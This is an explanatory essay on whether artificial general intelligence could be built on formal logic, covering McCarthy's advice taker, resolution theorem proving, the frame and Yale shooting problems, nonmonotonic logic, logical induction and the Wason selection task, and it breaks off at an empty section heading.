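# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Can Be Built on Logic

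## What a logic-based mind would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and do about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. A logic-based AGI would store its knowledge as formulas, which are sentences in an exact artificial language, and would think by deriving new formulas from the stored ones according to fixed rules. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the idea in 1958 and argued for it throughout his career. Today's most general AI systems are instead built on language models, which are neural networks that developers train to continue text. Nobody writes down the knowledge in these models as formulas. People still disagree about whether a logic-based system could become similarly general, and about how much it would need besides logic.

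The idea of a mind built on logic is older than the computer. In the late nineteenth century, Gottlob Frege's work on logic led to an exact definition of proof as a series of steps from one formula to the next, each allowed by a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, many logicians then considered the possibility that the same language could express all thinking, not only mathematics. The entry adds that even mathematics is not fully covered, since a good deal of classical mathematics does not fit into first-order logic, the most commonly used version.

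### A broken mug

First-order logic is the standard formal language for objects, their properties and the relations between them. It has names for objects, predicates for properties and relations, the connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"), and two quantifiers, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("for some"). Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that it is the least expressive language that would suffice for a versatile machine. In some simpler languages that AI researchers had tried, a designer cannot state that one of two facts holds without stating which, or that all members of a class share a property without listing them.

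Suppose someone drops a mug in a kitchen. A knowledge base, the stock of formulas that a logic-based system treats as known, might contain these five:

1. Ceramic(mug). The mug is ceramic.
2. ∀x (Ceramic(x) → Brittle(x)). Everything ceramic is brittle.
3. FellOn(mug, floor). The mug fell on the floor.
4. Hard(floor). The floor is hard.
5. ∀x ∀y (Brittle(x) ∧ FellOn(x, y) ∧ Hard(y) → Broken(x)). Any brittle thing that falls on a hard thing is broken.

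The query is whether Broken(mug) holds. A person sees the answer at once, but a machine needs a rule of inference, which takes formulas of certain shapes and returns a new formula. The rule depends only on the formulas' shapes. As Nilsson pointed out, the English words in the formulas are there to help the designer, and a program would run just the same if "Brittle" were renamed "G023".

A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a formula from given premises. Most theorem provers of the classical period used a rule called resolution, which Robinson (1965) introduced in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle*. Resolution works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". Since "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", premise 2 becomes ¬Ceramic(x) ∨ Brittle(x), and premise 5 becomes ¬Brittle(x) ∨ ¬FellOn(x, y) ∨ ¬Hard(y) ∨ Broken(x).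 Clauses omit the quantifier "for all" because a variable in a clause stands for anything. The other three premises are already clauses.

To apply the rule, the program finds two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its denial. It removes the statement and its denial, then joins what remains of the two clauses into a new one. If the statements contain variables, the program first looks for a substitution that makes them match, which is called unification.

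Resolution also argues backwards. The program adds the denial of the query to the premises and tries to reach a contradiction.

| Line | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ¬Broken(mug) | denial of the query |
| 7 | ¬Brittle(mug) ∨ ¬FellOn(mug, y) ∨ ¬Hard(y) | 5 and 6, with x = mug |
| 8 | ¬Ceramic(mug) ∨ ¬FellOn(mug, y) ∨ ¬Hard(y) | 2 and 7, with x = mug |
| 9 | ¬FellOn(mug, y) ∨ ¬Hard(y) | 1 and 8 |
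| 10 | ¬Hard(floor) | 3 and 9, with y = floor |
| 11 | the empty clause | 4 and 10 |

The empty clause is a list of alternatives with none left, so nothing could make it true. So the five premises and the denial cannot all be true, and if the premises are true, the mug is broken.

Logicians judge a set of rules by its soundness and completeness, both of which are defined using models. An interpretation assigns objects and relations to the names and predicates, and a model of some formulas is an interpretation that makes them all true. A conclusion follows from the premises if it is true in all of their models. Rules are sound if every conclusion they derive follows from the premises, and complete if they can derive every conclusion that follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* describes soundness as not having too many deductions and completeness as having enough.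 Resolution is sound, and it is complete in the backwards sense that the example illustrates, meaning that whenever a conclusion follows, a finite series of steps leads from the premises and the conclusion's denial to the empty clause.

These guarantees are strong, but soundness ensures true conclusions only when the premises are true. Premise 5 is false as it stands, since a mug that drops one centimetre usually survives, but the program still derives Broken(mug). Adding the fact that the mug dropped only one centimetre would not help, because in ordinary logic an extra premise never removes a conclusion. For this reason, researchers later developed nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

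Completeness sets no limit on how long a search takes. The search may never end if the query does not follow from the premises, and even if it does follow, the program still has to find the right steps among those available. In the mug example, five inferences are possible at the start, and the table follows just one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) works through an even smaller problem, with three premises, in two ways. A program that generates every possible consequence, level by level, reaches the contradiction at line 21, after deriving one formula six times. A program that always resolves against its latest result reaches it at line 8. Research problems need derivations of thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps. Methods for choosing which inference to try next are called search guidance, and Robinson knew from the start that his rule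 needed some. He called the procedure that follows directly from his completeness proof "quite inefficient" and devoted the last part of his paper to ways of narrowing the search.

Earlier logicians had kept each step of a proof small enough for a person to see at once that it was correct. Robinson was not trying to imitate human thought, and he saw no reason to keep to that limit when a computer does the work. So a resolution proof is good evidence that a conclusion follows from its premises, but very little evidence about how people reach it.

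### The advice taker and naive physics

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) described a program called the advice taker, which had not yet been built. McCarthy had presented the proposal at a conference in Teddington, England, in November 1958. Programs that proved theorems already existed, but they worked on formulas using proof-finding methods written in the program code. McCarthy wanted to express the methods as formulas too, so that a user with little or no knowledge of the program's inner workings could improve its behaviour by making statements to it.

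McCarthy's reason had to do with learning. His final goal was a program that learns from experience as effectively as people do, and one known approach was to let a machine generate behaviours and try them out. He thought this hopeless for programs in their usual form, because useful behaviours are extremely rare among possible programs and a small, interesting change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the code. He compared it to altering a blueprint at random, which mostly yields parts that don't fit together. In a declarative language, adding one sentence can make an interesting change. He concluded that a program can learn something only if it is capable of being told it. That inference is open to question, since a child learns to balance without being able to take instruction in it, but it explains why a researcher interested in learning began with logic.

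He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it knows and what it is told. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Sixteen premises describe the case. They include particular facts, such as at(car, home) and drivable(county), and general rules, such as one saying that if you and your car are at one place in a drivable region, you can drive to another place in it. The advice taker would deduce do(go(desk, car, walking)) from these premises in about eight steps, and deducing a formula of that kind makes the program carry out the action.

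McCarthy expected little of the deduction routine. Any intelligence would lie in choosing which premises to give it, since applying it to everything in memory would take too long. He sketched a filing system in which the program would look first for facts filed under the exact goal of being at the airport, then under the goal of being at any place, then under wanting anything at all. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, called the paper half-baked. He asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the relevant ones, and why it should conclude that the man should walk to his car when he could just as well call a taxi. McCarthy answered that the logic was meant to be faultless but that nobody could guarantee the premises. He had already left the question of relevance for a later paper. In a progress report at MIT, McCarthy and Minsky mentioned a language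 for manipulating symbolic expressions in which they planned to program the advice taker. That language became Lisp, which was a mainstay of AI programming for decades.

An advice taker needs an enormous number of facts like drivable(county). In 1978 Patrick Hayes, who had worked with McCarthy on the foundations of the approach, proposed writing out the facts of one whole domain, the physics of everyday life. Blackwell (2000) summarises the plan in *Naive Physics*. The formulas were to cover a large part of the everyday world in dense detail and within one framework. They were to describe it as most people think of it, including notions that a physicist would reject, such as a "force" of sucking. Hayes advised against writing programs yet. He feared that the compromises needed to make a program run would spoil the description, and that its makers would believe the description correct because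 the program ran. He pictured a committee whose members would each take a cluster of related concepts (liquids, support, inside and outside) and meet now and then to fit the clusters together.

The committee never met. According to Blackwell, nearly everyone in the field that grew up around the manifesto cited it, but most did the opposite of what it recommended and built reasoning programs for restricted domains. A few researchers stayed closer to the plan. Shanahan's *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning* gives formulas for cracking an egg. Davis's *Pouring Liquids* (2010) gives a first-order theory from which it follows that someone can pour a liquid from one container into another, given only rough information about the containers' shapes and movements. Both papers support the view that logic can capture an everyday inference, but they are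 weak evidence that it can capture a wide range of them, because each is a whole paper on a single kitchen task.

### Three claims under one name

The phrase "logic-based AGI" covers at least three claims, and a person can hold some of them without the others.

The *knowledge claim* is that a machine's knowledge should take the form of formulas. Nilsson defends it by arguing that formulas are versatile, because a stored sentence can serve purposes the designer never thought of and is easier to change than a piece of program. Hayes's manifesto makes almost only this claim, since he left open how any program would use the formulas.

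The *inference claim* is that thinking should consist of inference over those formulas. It presupposes the knowledge claim, because inference needs formulas to start from. McCarthy's advice taker embodies both claims.

The *design claim* concerns the engineers more than the machine. On this view, they should work out a mind's mechanisms by analysis, starting from a specification of what the mind must do. The author of a route planner works this way when he first defines "shortest route" and then proves that a procedure finds it. The planner need not contain formulas or perform inference, so a system can satisfy the design claim without satisfying the knowledge or inference claims. A theorem prover whose search guidance came from training would satisfy those two claims but not the design claim.

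McCarthy held a version of the design claim as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) attributes to him the view that no one will be able to implement reasoning about a domain without a logical account of it, even if the finished program never proves a theorem. The entry calls this view controversial and points to machine learning, which typically produces systems with no discernible relation to logic. The claim is hard to maintain in this strong form now that language models answer questions about mugs and airports without anyone having given them a logical account of either. One can still hold the milder view that logical analysis is one workable way to build a mind, or that it is the way that best lets the builders predict what the mind will do.

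Most objections to logic-based AGI bear directly on only one of these claims. However a program searches, the knowledge claim is in doubt if some knowledge is hard or impossible to put into sentences, or if everyday rules have more exceptions than anyone can list. Nilsson retells McCarthy's example of the second problem, that a car with fuel in the tank starts when you turn the key, unless the carburettor is broken, the tank also contains water, or someone has put a potato in the exhaust pipe. The labour of writing everything down is also a problem for the knowledge claim, and the main test of it is the Cyc project, which has been entering common knowledge by hand since the 1980s.

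In 1987, after years of working in the logical tradition, Drew McDermott argued that people mostly do not think by deduction. This is an objection to the inference claim, as is the complaint that proof search is too slow. Someone like Hayes can accept both and keep writing formulas. Nilsson defended the inference claim by widening it. He treated sound inference as only one component of reasoning and allowed the machine to guess as well, for instance by concluding from many green emeralds that all emeralds are green. This makes the claim easier to believe, but the machine can now reach conclusions that soundness does not guarantee.

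A different argument against the design claim is that intelligence arises from so many interacting parts that no one could derive the parts from a description of the whole. Even if that is right, the parts might include formulas.

### Pure logic and a logical core

Nilsson described a machine as a set of sentences, its knowledge base, with two procedures, one that updates the sentences and one that uses them to choose an action. In one of his examples, a robot's job is to paint boxes green, and its action procedure paints any object that the knowledge base lists as a box. If the knowledge base contains only "everything blue is a box" and "G17 is blue", the robot does nothing until the updating procedure derives "G17 is a box".

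Designers can put a machine's competence in its procedures or in its sentences. At one extreme, the procedures are special-purpose code for a task such as painting boxes. At the other, the procedures are general and everything specific to the task is in the sentences. The second extreme is a purely logical architecture, in which all knowledge is formulas and all thinking is inference over them. Even the advice on which inference to try next would be a formula, as McCarthy wanted. Such a machine still needs some ordinary machinery to run the inference rule and connect it to the world. The advice taker, for example, had a routine for answering the question "where am I". Nilsson wrote that no one yet knew how far designers could go in this direction while keeping reasonable efficiency.

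Nilsson guessed that efficient reasoning systems would rely very heavily on shortcuts and keep deduction as a powerful fallback. One shortcut he favoured was semantic attachment, in which the program links a predicate directly to a piece of code or a data structure. To find out whether a mug is heavier than a plate, such a program compares two stored numbers, while a purely logical program would derive the answer from axioms of arithmetic.

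A design like that has a logical core, with inference machinery and formulas at the centre and other parts around them. How far it departs from the original programme depends on what the other parts are. A table of weights is as orderly as any formula, and an engineer can prove that it gives the same answers the axioms would give. A complex addition, by contrast, is a part that someone found by trial or training and whose effect nobody can calculate in advance. An example is a neural network that engineers train on past proofs and use to choose the next inference, if no one can work out from its internal rules what it will choose. Defenders of a logical core generally accept some complex additions, but they disagree with their critics about how many a mind would need and how much of the thinking those additions would do.

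### Three meanings of "complex"

"Complex" is a troublesome word in this debate, because people use it for three properties that have little to do with one another.

In one sense, a system is complex if nobody can derive its overall behaviour by analysis from the rules its parts follow. An example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules fit in a few lines and a computer applies them in an instant, but there is no general way to tell whether a starting pattern will eventually die out except to run it and watch.

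Something can also be complex because it needs a long description. A telephone directory is complex in this sense because it holds a great deal of information, even though looking up a number is quick and changing one entry doesn't affect the others. The technical measure of this complexity is description length, the size of the shortest program that produces the thing.

Computer scientists usually use "complexity" to mean the time and memory a procedure needs. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation is short, and its author can prove in advance that it never makes a mistake, but no computer could finish calculating its first move.

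Bar-Hillel and McCarthy were already shifting between these meanings in 1958. Bar-Hillel told McCarthy that to make the airport argument sound, "its complexity will have to be increased by many orders of magnitude". He was thinking of length, since the argument lacked premises about flight times, distances and the speed of the car. McCarthy agreed that the model would have to grow, but replied that the conceptual difficulties already appear in the small version and that solving them there would make it easy to add the rest. This is a fair answer if a larger knowledge base is merely longer, but not if each new premise also slows the search or if premises interfere with one another in ways that no one can foresee. Bar-Hillel's question about picking out the relevant facts was a reason to worry at least about the search.

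Length mainly threatens the knowledge claim, because someone or something has to supply all those formulas. Slowness threatens the inference claim, and tangledness threatens the design claim. Fixing one of these problems can cause another. For example, engineers who find a prover too slow may train a neural network to guide it, which makes the prover faster but adds a part that none of them can analyse.

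## Whether everyday reasoning is deduction

The best-known attack on the inference claim is Drew McDermott's *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), in which he explained why he had given up on the logical programme. He had earlier contributed to that programme by helping to invent nonmonotonic logic and writing formal theories of time and action. His main target was Hayes's plan for a naive physics. The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed the essay with replies from other researchers.

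### McDermott's argument

McDermott reconstructed the case for the programme as a chain of premises, roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent program needs a great deal of knowledge.
2. The program must contain that knowledge in some form.
3. Researchers can and should write the knowledge down before they write the programs that use it.
4. For this they need a notation whose meaning does not depend on any program, and logic is the only candidate.
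5. A large share of ordinary thinking is deduction.

McDermott thought the plan fails without premise 5. A formula gets its meaning from its models, and as far as inference goes, models determine only whether a conclusion follows from given premises. So a researcher who writes formulas without a program in mind can test them only by checking what follows from them. If people mostly reach their conclusions in some other way, that test misses most of what the formulas are for, and nobody can tell good formulas from bad ones until a program uses them.

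One of McDermott's examples was an empty soda cup. Someone who finds one concludes that somebody drank the soda and left the cup behind. This inference from effect to cause does not strictly follow, since the wind could have carried the cup there. Plans are similar, in that a traveller who sets off for the airport expects to arrive but could not prove it. McDermott concluded that researchers had to start by writing programs and treat stored knowledge as material for those programs to manipulate. He did not measure how much of ordinary thought resembles his examples, so readers have to judge that for themselves.

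McCarthy saw the essay before it appeared and replied in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that the step from the cup to its cause includes something besides deduction, but held that deduction is also essential to it. On plans, he separated reasoning within a model of the situation, which he thought was very like proof, from deciding that the model fits the world well enough, which takes other kinds of reasoning. Suppose someone drops a barometer off a building to find the building's height. If the barometer falls for three seconds, we can deduce from the formula s = ½gt² that the height is about 44 metres, but choosing that formula takes common sense. McCarthy concedes a good deal here, because machines can already do the calculation easily and choosing the formula is harder for them.

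Jon Doyle, who had invented one of the nonmonotonic logics with McDermott, defended Premise 3. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) accepted most of the critique but thought McDermott's conclusion was too gloomy. He argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so it should be judged by whether it is rational given what the agent wants. Most of the conclusions that follow from a person's beliefs are not worth drawing, and two agents with the same beliefs can be "competent or comatose, depending on their motivations." Researchers can still write a specification before a program, provided that it covers the agent's preferences and plans as well as its beliefs. Doyle thus gave up the inference claim but kept the design claim.

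In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Carl Hewitt of MIT (1986) challenged the earlier premises, 1 and 2. He pointed out that an organisation can have plenty of knowledge and still be weak, and can have abilities that nobody has written down. His main complaint was that McDermott had discussed only the conclusions that deduction fails to reach, when the deeper problem is that real knowledge contradicts itself. Different experts' theories of a nuclear plant will imply both that it is safe on a given day and that it is not, and deduction offers no way to choose between them.

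Such a conflict ruins a resolution prover of the kind described earlier, because Safe(plant) and ¬Safe(plant) resolve at once to the empty clause, whatever the query was. The program would then report a proof that the mug is broken and, if asked, a proof that it isn't. Hewitt proposed keeping many small theories, each consistent, and settling conflicts between them by debate and negotiation. A designer can do this and still store everything as formulas, but something other than deduction has to settle the conflicts.

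### The frame problem

McDermott's strongest evidence came from the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes had named in 1969. A program that makes plans has to work out what will be true after an action, and most facts will be the same as before. The problem is how to say this in logic without listing everything the action doesn't change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses the example of a red object in a house. Under one formula, painting an object gives it the new colour, and under another, moving an object puts it in the new place. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. We can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The designer can add two frame axioms, under which moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't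 change its position. But M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms, so with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, a designer would need nearly 100,000 just to specify what the actions don't change.

The designer would like to write a single default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. First-order logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions, which was also the problem with the mug that drops only one centimetre. In 1980 three groups published logics meant to handle such rules. McCarthy's circumscription considers only those models of the premises in which as few things as possible are exceptions. Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules of the form "if you believe A, and B is consistent with what you believe, conclude B." McDermott and Doyle's logic adds an operator for consistency.

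### A gun, a wait and a shot

For several years most researchers assumed that these logics solved the frame problem. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, checked, using a story so simple that nobody could dispute the right answer. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots Fred. Their theory, now known as the Yale shooting problem, has four axioms:

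1. Fred is alive in the starting situation, S0.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded and someone shoots, Fred is dead afterwards, and the shooting counts as an exception to Fred's staying alive.
4. Whatever is true before an event is true after it, unless the event counts as an exception for that fact.

The fourth axiom is the default: ∀f ∀e ∀s (Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, Result(e, s))), where f is a fact, e an event and s a situation, and Ab stands for "abnormal". No axiom mentions any effect of waiting. Everyone expects the axioms to imply that Fred dies, but two courses of events fit them with equally few exceptions.

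| Situation | Intended course | Unwanted course |
|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The only exception | shooting ends Fred's life | waiting unloads the gun |

In default logic, the difference comes from the order in which a reasoner applies the defaults. A reasoner that starts with the earliest event assumes that loading did not affect Fred and that waiting did not affect the gun. The gun was therefore loaded in S2, and by axiom 3 the shooting must have been an exception to Fred's staying alive. The rules also allow a reasoner to start with the last event and assume that the shooting was not an exception. By axiom 3, the gun was then not loaded in S2. Since it was loaded in S1, axiom 4 implies that the waiting was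 an exception for the gun. Each order yields what Reiter called an extension, a consistent set of beliefs to which no further default applies. Hanks and McDermott counted something as a conclusion only if it belongs to every extension, so the theory's only conclusion about Fred's final state is that he is alive or dead.

Some theories should have two extensions. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, a sensible reasoner has no view on whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist, because the two defaults conflict. The shooting story, however, has only one default, and people have no doubt about the outcome. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in circumscription, default logic and McDermott's own logic, and again with a different way of representing time.

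McCarthy read an early version in January 1986. In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986) he accepted that the problem was important but was surprised by "the generality of your pessimistic conclusions about logic" on so little evidence. To show that logic could not handle such reasoning, he wrote, one would have to find a general property of it that no logic-based system could have. He added that researchers had done this once already, when they noticed that everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic and that no existing logic was. His demand was fair, and he turned out to be right about this particular problem.

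### How later logics kill Fred

Yoav Shoham proposed that a reasoner should prefer the courses of events in which exceptions happen as late as possible. The exception comes with the shot in the intended course, but earlier, during the wait, in the unwanted one, so the reasoner prefers the intended course and concludes that Fred dies. Vladimir Lifschitz got the same effect with a form of circumscription that minimises exceptions one point at a time, earlier points first. By October McCarthy had reported two formalisms from his group that handled Fred's death, and an appendix to his *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* gives Lifschitz's causal axioms for the problem.

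Hanks and McDermott were not impressed by the first repairs. They thought the real theory of reasoning was now the preference for late exceptions, which people had worked out by thinking about guns and time, and that the logic merely restated it. Researchers had originally hoped for a simple, general extension of logic that would give the right defaults in any domain. They had a point, because the preference for late exceptions gives wrong answers in other domains. Suppose you park your car, leave it for two nights and find it gone. If exceptions happen as late as possible, the car must have vanished just before you came back, although a thief could have taken it at any time.

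Repairs based on causes avoid this and are less tailored to one story. In Hudson Turner's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every fact in an acceptable course of events must have a cause. An action causes its effects, and a fact that merely persists keeps the cause it had before. Waiting has no effects, so nothing could have caused the gun to become unloaded, and the course of events in which it does is unacceptable.

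It is also possible to do without defaults altogether. Schubert, in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, developed an idea of Andrew Haas's, which is to state which actions could have brought about a given kind of change. For example, if a robot was holding something and now is not, it must have put it down. Reiter combined statements like this with the effects of actions into a single formula for each property, called a successor state axiom. For the gun and for Fred, the two formulas are:

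- Holds(Loaded, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Holds(Loaded, s) ∧ a ≠ unload)
- Holds(Alive, Result(a, s)) ↔ Holds(Alive, s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Holds(Loaded, s))

The double arrow means "if and only if". The first formula implies that the gun is loaded after the loading, and that it is still loaded after the wait, because waiting is not unloading. The second formula then implies that Fred is dead after the shot. This is ordinary deduction, which a resolution prover can do. The designer needs only about N formulas instead of M × N.

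The double arrow also means that only unloading can ever empty the gun. If the designer later learns that damp can ruin the cartridges, adding that as a new formula produces a contradiction, so the old formula still has to be revised, now by the designer. McCarthy had wanted a program that its users could improve just by telling it things, and this solution gives up part of that goal.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem is more or less solved. Philosophers also use the name for the wider problem of how a mind knows which of its beliefs to reconsider when something happens. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should update the location of the cup and of any spoon in it, but not the temperature of the room. Most programs update only the facts specified as effects of an action, which is quick but may leave the spoon recorded as still in the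 cupboard. Jerry Fodor argued that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant, so no fixed list of what to check is enough. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone must first think of searching for them together. The successor state axioms do not address this wider problem, which is close to the question about relevance that Bar-Hillel put to McCarthy in 1958.

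### What the repairs cost

Nonmonotonic logic is harder to compute than ordinary logic. A default applies only if the program cannot prove an exception, so the program must establish that no such proof exists. No general procedure can do this. A program will therefore never be able to confirm that some correct default conclusions are justified. McDermott regarded this as a serious defect.

Doyle answered that the problem disappears if one treats a default as a preference for making an assumption. The program makes the assumption, records its reasons and withdraws it if it finds a conflict. This is easy to compute, but the program may at any moment hold contradictory beliefs that it has not yet detected.

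A program can always solve problems without quantifiers, but they remain hard. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, deciding whether a statement belongs to every extension is harder than ordinary propositional reasoning. Even a program that could instantly answer any question in ordinary propositional logic would, in the worst case, face exponentially many combinations of defaults.

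Successor state axioms need no consistency checks, but Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, notes that they solve only the representational part of the frame problem, which concerns the number of formulas. The inferential part remains, because a program that computes the full result of a plan must still carry each unchanged fact forward through each action. With 10,000 facts and a plan of twenty steps, that takes 200,000 inferences, almost all of which show only that a fact has not changed. Thielscher's own formalism updates a description of the whole state at each step, so the unchanged facts simply stay in it.

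Many people would use probability instead of defaults. The blog post *The History of the Frame Problem* (2017) calls it the most natural way to turn "all" into "most", since ordinary logic is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. In the shooting story, suppose a loaded gun stays loaded through a wait with probability 0.99 and a shot from a loaded gun always kills. Fred then dies with probability 0.99. This works because the modeller has specified the probability of each event given what came before it. If the modeller says only that guns usually stay loaded and people usually stay alive, the old ambiguity returns. The post reports that Judea Pearl used the shooting problem in 1988 to argue that probability alone is not enough. Pearl later built a theory of causation to supply what was missing.

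Probabilities are also hard to compute with. A full table of probabilities for 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Networks that record which facts depend directly on which others make the table far smaller. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Approximations are often good enough in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the end of the 1980s probabilistic methods were clearly preferable to nonmonotonic logic in many applications.

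### Guessing in mathematics

In 2008 Abram Demski, who later became a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a machine limited to infallible inference would fall short even in mathematics, where deduction should work best. His argument begins with the fact that first-order logic cannot fully characterize most of the things mathematicians study.

People seem to understand perfectly well which numbers they mean by "the whole numbers", yet no set of first-order axioms describes only those numbers. Suppose we start with any first-order axioms that are true of the whole numbers, then add a name c and the infinitely many premises c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof uses only finitely many premises, and any finite number of these are true if c is large enough, so the whole set is consistent. By the completeness theorem, it therefore has a model in which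 c is greater than every ordinary number. Stronger logics can exclude such models, but no set of proof rules for them is both sound and complete.

Demski proposed that people understand mathematics by making inferences they may have to take back. His model was a computer that may revise its output. No program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. But a program that may revise its answer can start with "it never stops", run the other program, and switch to "it stops" if that happens. It changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one, but there is no general way to tell when its answer is final. Demski concluded that the ability to make fallible inferences distinguishes people from formal systems, and that a machine without it could not understand mathematics.

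The first half of this is standard logic, but the conclusion about understanding is much less secure, and Demski himself called part of the idea speculation. First-order axioms for sets are enough for nearly all the proofs that mathematicians publish, even though they do not fully determine what a set is. A machine that revises its guesses still cannot answer every question about numbers. For example, no such machine can decide for every revising program whether it will ever settle on an answer. Demski replied by allowing revising programs that consult other revising programs, and so on upwards, which takes the proposal far from any computer someone could build. Revisable inference clearly does add a way to hold opinions about statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, as working mathematicians do all the time.

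Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for such opinions. It requires certainty about everything that follows from what one already knows, so an ideal reasoner would give every theorem probability 1 as soon as it accepted the axioms. People are often unsure of things that follow from what they know, such as whether 10,000,019 is prime. About 6% of numbers that size are prime, and the figure rises to about 23% once you notice that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The number is in fact prime, so the theory would have required you to give that probability 1 from the start.

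In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a theory of how such estimates should behave. They imagined a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so that its price acts as the statement's probability. Meanwhile, a theorem prover settles statements one after another. The prices count as good if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They proved that an algorithm can set such prices, that the price of each provable statement approaches 1, and that if one statement implies another, the second ends up at least as probable as the first. They also proved that the prices reflect patterns among statements long before the prover can settle them.

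The algorithm is computable but far too slow to be practical, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. Its prices attach to formulas, and the theorem prover eventually corrects them. The prices therefore do not replace proof, which matters for the dispute about deduction.

### Four cards

Psychologists have tested directly whether people reason by deduction. In the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, the experimenter shows a person four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides read A, K, 4 and 7. The person must choose exactly the cards that need turning over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the right choice is A and 7. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, since the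 rule allows any letter on its other side.

Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason summarised the results for 128 people in 1970. Only five (4%) chose correctly. The most common choices were A and 4 (46%) and A alone (33%). In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave people a task of the same form, with the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over nineteen. The cards stood for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Nearly three-quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. If people applied a general rule of inference to the form of a sentence, as a theorem prover does, the change of subject should have made no difference.

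Even the errors may be good answers to a question about probabilities, though not to the question the experimenter asked. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people treat the task as a search for evidence. When the things a rule mentions are rare, as they usually are in daily life, checking the equivalents of A and 4 is the most informative choice on average.

A defender of logic can accept all of this and reply that human error doesn't limit what machines can do. People are also poor at long division, and a program that looks for the cards that could refute the rule will choose A and 7 every time. This is a convincing reply to the card experiments, but it doesn't address the soda cup example, where people get the right answer and a machine restricted to deduction from what it knows would not reach it.

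### What is left of the three claims

David Israel, another logician in AI, treated McDermott as a disillusioned believer, though a reasonable one. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) first asked what "logicism" is supposed to be, since how much McDermott's critique damages it depends on the answer. Israel had argued in 1980 that logic is about what follows from what, not what a person should believe. Someone whose beliefs imply something absurd may do better to drop a belief than to accept the absurdity, and logic does not determine which to do. On that view, it was a mistake from the start to expect a logic, monotonic or not, to be a theory of thinking.

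The inference claim is untenable if it means that all thinking is deduction. McCarthy and Doyle gave up that version in their replies, and Nilsson had never held it. A weaker version is still tenable, in which a machine guesses, deduces what its guesses imply, and withdraws the ones that cause problems.

The knowledge claim holds up best. Researchers solved the technical part of the frame problem with better formulas, although the problem had looked like a limit on what formulas could express. Defaults, causes and even the probabilities in logical induction all attach or apply to formulas. Hewitt's point counts against a single consistent knowledge base, but a designer can divide the knowledge up.

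The record on the design claim is mixed. Several of the field's best logicians trusted a default rule that failed on a story with three events, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to derive a whole mind by analysis. But analysis also exposed the failure and produced the first repairs within months. All of these designs still require a good deal of deduction, and the guessing does not make it any faster.

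## Whether proof search can be made fast enough

Critics who say that deduction cannot scale mean that its running time grows so steeply with the size of the problem that faster computers hardly help. Computer scientists describe this growth by relating the number of steps to the length of the input, n. Doubling the input quadruples the time for a method that takes n² steps, while adding one symbol doubles the time for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A method is polynomial if its running time stays below some fixed power of n, and theorists usually call a problem tractable only if a polynomial method solves it.

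### Ten choices at every step

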